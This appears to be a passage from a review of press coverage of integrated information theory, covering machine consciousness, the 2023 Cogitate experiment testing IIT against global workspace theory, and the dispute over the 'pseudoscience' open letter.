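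Koch also mostly presents the verdict as the implication of one theory. He compares IIT with the global neuronal workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and says that a faithful simulation of a person would be conscious if the workspace theory were right. He discloses that he has contributed to IIT. In places, though, he states the theory's implications as fact. He writes that IIT "proves" that two networks with the same inputs and outputs can differ in phi, which is fair, but then that one of them "experiences something" while the other feels nothing, which follows only if IIT is true. He gives no figures for the "minute" phi of computers and does not mention that in 2012 he gave The Atlantic an answer more favorable to computers.

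Mind Matters' *Can Machines Be Given Consciousness?* (2020) summarized the article by calling Koch "unsure". The word is understandable, since Koch described two theories with opposite answers and a contest between them, but it poorly describes someone whose latest book's subtitle said that consciousness can't be computed. Koch also remained the theory's usual spokesman on machines, even in JPT's *Can AI Become Conscious?*, an interview in a magazine for petroleum engineers.

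### Chatbots

Chatbots made machine consciousness a regular news subject after 2022, but journalists seldom quoted Tononi about it. MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023) opened with Chalmers, whom the organizers of a major AI conference had invited the year before. When journalists did mention Tononi, it was often as the creator of a theory that someone else was explaining or had moved on from.

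Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer who worked on IIT as Tononi's doctoral student, is an example of the latter. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, he mentions this background and says that, of the hundreds of existing theories, "Probably none of them" is correct. He aims to rule out consciousness in large language models without first deciding which theory is right. He presents his conclusion as a proof about theories of consciousness in general, while the verdict in Koch's article depends on accepting IIT.

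A Big Think interview about IIT did bring up functionalism, but the interviewee confused it with physicalism, a broader view. The interviewee described physicalism as the view that everything is fundamentally physical "and you can simulate it", and called this computational functionalism. Many physicalists would disagree. Searle, for example, thought that consciousness is a biological process in the brain and that no program could produce it by itself. People can therefore doubt that chatbots are conscious without giving up physicalism, though the interview might lead readers to think otherwise.

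The most prominent denial of machine consciousness in early 2026 came from the journalist Michael Pollan, whose book *A World Appears* discusses IIT along with the workspace theory. Headlines stated his conclusion without conditions, including Michigan Public's *Michael Pollan says AI may 'think' — but it will never be conscious* (2026) and Scientific American's *Michael Pollan explains why AI will never replicate human consciousness*. "Never" goes further than IIT, which allows for conscious machines with the right hardware. It is also hard to reconcile with Pollan's remark, quoted by Michigan Public, that "nobody knows" how the brain generates subjective experience, since without knowing that it is difficult to be sure that no machine could ever do the same.

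In an October 2026 commentary in Nature, Tononi, Anil Seth and Ned Block concluded that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious, however intelligent it is, and that researchers should assume by default that it is not conscious. In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) objected that they define intelligence so broadly, as "performing functions", that anything cognitive scientists can measure in an AI counts as intelligence and never as a sign of consciousness. He argued that this rules out AI consciousness by argument rather than by experiment.

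## The 2023 brain experiment and the "pseudoscience" letter in the press

IIT returned to the news in 2023 because of an experiment on human brains. The experiment tested it against global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France and his colleagues developed in the early 2000s. Most signals from the senses never reach awareness. According to the workspace theory, a signal reaches awareness when it sets off a sudden burst of activity called ignition, in which neurons with long connections broadcast it across the brain. Many of these neurons are in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. IIT's supporters instead expect consciousness to arise at the back of the brain, where they think the dense local wiring produces the highest phi.

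The experiment was an adversarial collaboration. Supporters of both theories helped design it and agreed beforehand which results would count against each theory, while researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analyzed the data. Planning began at a meeting that Koch hosted in Seattle, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for the work. The team called itself the Cogitate Consortium.

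Nature published the full results in April 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, by Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues. Of the 256 people who took part, 120 had fMRI scans, which track blood flow, and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

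The volunteers saw pictures of faces, objects, letters or meaningless letter-like shapes, one at a time. Each picture appeared for between half a second and a second and a half, and faced forward, left or right. The volunteers pressed a button when they saw either of two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. Letters did not matter for that task, so the researchers could look for brain activity that came from seeing a letter rather than from having to respond to it.

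All the pictures were easy to see, so the experiment didn't compare seeing something with failing to see it, and some of the activity it recorded may have nothing to do with consciousness. The researchers accepted this because they were looking for predictions that failed. If a signal that a theory requires is missing even when someone looks straight at a clear picture, the theory's supporters can't attribute its absence to the picture being too faint.

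### What the recordings showed

The theories differed on where the brain holds information about what a person sees, so the researchers trained a program to tell faces from objects using brain activity. With data from the implanted electrodes, the program was right more than 95% of the time for the back of the brain and about 70% of the time for the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program could also use activity from the back of the brain, but not from the prefrontal cortex, to tell which way a face was pointing. This is hard for the workspace theory to explain, since the volunteers saw which way the faces pointed. The team had agreed in advance that this test was not critical for IIT, because phi depends on how a system affects itself and not on what an outside observer can read from it.

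The timing of the activity mattered more. IIT predicted that activity in the back of the brain would last as long as the picture did, while the workspace theory predicted a short burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. Of 657 electrodes at the back, 25 followed the picture's duration, which was enough for IIT to pass. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. Many responded when the picture appeared but not when it vanished, even though what the person saw had changed. IIT's result was not strong either, because information about which way a face was pointing faded from the back of the brain after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen, and the MEG recordings supported neither theory.

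IIT did worst on its prediction about connections between brain areas. It predicted that, for as long as the picture was visible, areas specialized for faces or objects would stay synchronized at high frequencies with the areas that first process visual signals. The researchers found only brief synchrony at low frequencies, which they called the most direct challenge to IIT. They had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. IIT's supporters blamed this sparse coverage and suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. The workspace theory also failed the agreed test of connections, but its prediction did better in an exploratory analysis that used a different measure.

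These results provide very little evidence about machine consciousness. Nobody calculated phi for the volunteers' brains, and Ferrante and colleagues wrote that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly. They tested supporters' predictions about where in the brain the processes described by each theory occur. IIT's prediction about the back of the brain combines the theory's mathematics with assumptions about the brain's wiring, so if the prediction fails, supporters can change the assumptions and keep the mathematics. The theory's argument against conscious computers does not use those assumptions, so it would have survived even if IIT had failed every test. Passing every test would have given the argument little support, since several other theories also locate visual consciousness at the back of the brain. Yet the two theories differ most plainly about machines,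 as Koch pointed out in Scientific American.

### The bet and the scoreboard

The consortium presented its first results in a New York theater on June 23, 2023, before independent researchers had reviewed them. Koch also lost a bet to Chalmers that evening. In 1998, after a night in the bars of Bremen, he had wagered a case of wine that within 25 years scientists would find a neural correlate of consciousness, a process in the brain that always accompanies conscious experience. Nobody could later remember the exact terms, but the Swedish science journalist Per Snaprud had interviewed Chalmers the morning after the bet and still had the tape, as he recalls in *Scientists Portrayed as Mass Murderers*, an article about the dispute that followed the presentation. The organizers played the tape on stage, and Koch gave Chalmers the wine.

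Nature's news report, by Mariana Lenharo, gave the score in its headline as "philosopher 1, neuroscientist 0". Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* and Nautilus (2023) also led with the bet. These outlets declared Chalmers the winner. Koch had made the bet six years before Tononi published IIT, and losing it did not mean that IIT had lost to the workspace theory. Mindplex's *Decades-long bet on consciousness ends*, a short item citing Nature's report, said that both theories had "failed". This is too strong, because each had passed some of its tests. Quanta Magazine (2023) wrote that neither theory was the outright winner, and compared the announcement to that of a sporting event.

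According to Snaprud, the presenters showed successful predictions in green rectangles and failed ones in red, and IIT had the most green. Counting rectangles was a poor way to compare the theories, because the team had weighted the predictions differently in advance and one of IIT's critical predictions had failed.

Zimmer's report for The New York Times, *2 Leading Theories of Consciousness Square Off* (2023), kept some of the sporting language. He wrote "Score one for the Integrated Information Theory" after describing the lasting activity at the back of the brain. But he called the results mixed, said the workspace theory's predictions had held up in other tests, and quoted Anil Seth's view that neither theory was sufficient. Dehaene was "quite happy" with the outcome. Melanie Boly, Tononi's colleague at Wisconsin, thought the results confirmed IIT's predictions overall.

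Zimmer did not mention the missing synchrony, so readers learned of a specific correct prediction from IIT but no incorrect ones. The article also did not mention Tononi, phi or machines, although Zimmer had introduced the newspaper's readers to the theory through Tononi in 2010.

### The open letter

In mid-September 2023, 124 researchers, including the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Patricia Churchland, signed an open letter titled "The integrated information theory of consciousness as pseudoscience". Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist then at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan, had begun drafting it after the New York event. One of his co-authors, Megan Peters of the University of California, Irvine, had watched the presentation there. She told Snaprud that the presentation had felt like a horse race, and that IIT was bound to do well because the experiments never seriously challenged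 its central claims.

Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* quoted the letter at length. The signatories argued that the experiment had tested only "some idiosyncratic predictions made by certain theorists", which had no real logical connection to IIT's core ideas, so the findings did not show that the theory was "dominant", "well-established" or "leading". They added that, according to the theory, an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious, possibly more so than a human, and so could organoids (bits of tissue grown in a dish), very early fetuses and, on some interpretations, plants. Tononi had defended the claim about the grid against Aaronson in 2014. Until the theory as a whole could be tested, the signatories wrote, "the pseudoscience label should indeed apply".

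They feared effects on the care of coma patients, stem cell research, animal and organoid testing, abortion, and "current debates on AI sentience and its regulation". They did not specify in this list which way IIT would push the debate about AI. A regulator who took the theory as established would presumably dismiss the idea that a chatbot on ordinary chips can suffer and worry more about neuromorphic hardware. But the letter's only example of a machine is the conscious grid, which gives the impression that IIT attributes consciousness to machines too readily.

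Hoel checked the letter's complaint about the press by going through the articles it cited. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, he argued that they had not exaggerated the evidence for IIT. According to Daily Nous, he added that they did not call the theory "dominant" or "well-established". Zimmer's headline did call it "leading", but that word can simply mean widely discussed, and a 2022 review had found 101 empirical studies involving IIT.

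Lau's deeper complaint was about how the theory had become so prominent. He asked whether academics had accepted it first or "popular noise" had forced them to acknowledge it. He told Snaprud that public agencies had spent little on consciousness research, so scientists depended on wealthy private donors and therefore on publicity. Koch, who gave many of the interviews about IIT, was also chief scientist of one of the foundations that fund the field. Koch's looser remarks, such as those about a sad or happy internet, support Lau's complaint. The June 2023 coverage supports it less, because the Times and Quanta both reported that the results were mixed.

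### Critics of the theory who rejected the label

Lenharo (2023) covered the letter for Nature in *Consciousness theory slammed as 'pseudoscience'*, which Scientific American reprinted as *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*. Lau told her that pseudoscience was something with little scientific support "that masquerades as if it is already very scientifically established". This definition concerns how people promote a theory, whereas the letter had based the label on whether the theory can be tested, so the two charges need different evidence. James Ladyman of the University of Bristol answered Lau's version in New Scientist, saying that exaggerated claims by some people do not turn a theory into pseudoscience.

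Seth, who does not support IIT, called the label "inflammatory". He said that IIT's core claims were harder to test than those of other theories because it was more ambitious, but that some of its predictions about brain activity could be tested. Liad Mudrik of Tel Aviv University, who helped lead the experiment, said her team had "managed to falsify one of its predictions". Her answer shows that IIT's supporters do make predictions that can be proved wrong, but it does not answer the letter's objection, since they can revise a prediction about synchrony without changing the theory's core claims.

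Hoel's latest book had several chapters on the theory's failures and limits, yet he too defended it. He told Lenharo that every theory of consciousness suffers from the lack of perfect brain scans, and that the letter had singled out IIT. Chalmers wrote on X that IIT had many problems, but that calling it pseudoscience was "like dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". Chalmers and Mudrik worried about the reputation of the whole field. A few weeks later, an examiner who had just heard that consciousness was pseudoscience asked one of Mudrik's doctoral students why they were discussing it at all. Lau objected that Chalmers had compared junior colleagues to mass murderers. By June 2024 Lau was leaving consciousness research, which he called "doomed".

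Lenharo reported the quarrel well but described the theory poorly. She wrote that IIT traces consciousness to the way a system processes information, gave "computer circuits" as an example of such a system, and said that more interconnected systems are more conscious. Her description is closer to functionalism than to IIT, in which extra connections can lower phi. A reader who knew only this description would expect IIT to support the idea of conscious computers. Lenharo mentioned Tononi once, as Hoel's former teacher and "a proponent" of IIT, without saying that he created the theory.

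Tononi said little to journalists. When Snaprud asked him about the letter in 2024, he answered that "some people accuse others of their own sins".

### The exchange in 2025

The critics expanded their letter into a paper for Nature Neuroscience, *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* by Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025). In the letter they had left open the possibility that IIT might one day become testable, but in the paper they argue that its core claims are "untestable even in principle".

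IIT itself gives a reason to take this seriously. Researchers learn whether people are conscious mainly by asking them, and no experiment that relies on answers could tell a conscious system from a feed-forward imitation of it. Other theories have a similar problem with machines, because nobody could check from the outside whether a computer with a global workspace felt anything. The philosopher Philip Goff described the general difficulty in The Conversation, writing that science normally explains things anyone can observe, but nobody can look into a brain and see what it feels.

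In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) replied that IIT starts from consciousness, which is subjective, and accounts for it in "objective, testable terms". Koch and Hoel were among the 22 authors. One could defend this claim by arguing that researchers can test a theory on people and then apply it where no test is possible, as scientists do in other fields. This defence would work if experiments on people supported phi over its rivals, but so far they have mostly tested stand-ins for phi or predictions that other theories share.

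The reply also presented the attack as a symptom of a crisis in the "dominant computational-functionalist paradigm". That may describe some of the signatories, but it does not answer the charge of pseudoscience, and not every critic of IIT is a functionalist, since Searle rejected both views.

Zimmer returned to the subject on April 30, 2025, the day the experiment appeared in Nature, in an article headlined *Two Theories of Consciousness Faced Off. The Ref Took a Beating*. He quoted the sharper parts of Tononi's reply, including the remark that the letter "had much fervor and little fact", but left out the argument about functionalism, the part most relevant to AI. He also reported, as Lenharo had not, that Lau, who had his own theory of consciousness, had reviewed the experiment for Nature in July 2023 and in effect recommended against it. Lau wrote that it was hard to argue that the project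 tested the theories "in a meaningful way".

Zimmer described the experiment less accurately than he had in 2023. He wrote that there were 267 volunteers, but his earlier article and the Nature paper both give 256. He also said that they played video games, catching colored disks while blurry faces drifted past. In 2023 he had mentioned a video game as a separate experiment that was still running, so he seems to have confused the two. He also wrote that all three recording methods gave the same overall results, but the MEG recordings did not support IIT's prediction about timing.

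Zimmer reported that both theories had made some accurate predictions and some wrong ones, and Scientific American called the result "effectively a draw". Joel Snyder, a psychologist who stood by the letter, told Zimmer that other theories could have produced the same predictions. Ferrante and colleagues partly agreed, although they considered IIT's failed prediction about connections more distinctive. The 2026 paper *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concluded that neither theory's central prediction had "survived intact".

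The two camps have continued to work together. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026), Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, set out plans for experiments on non-human primates and mice. Animal studies could supply the single-neuron recordings that the human experiment lacked.
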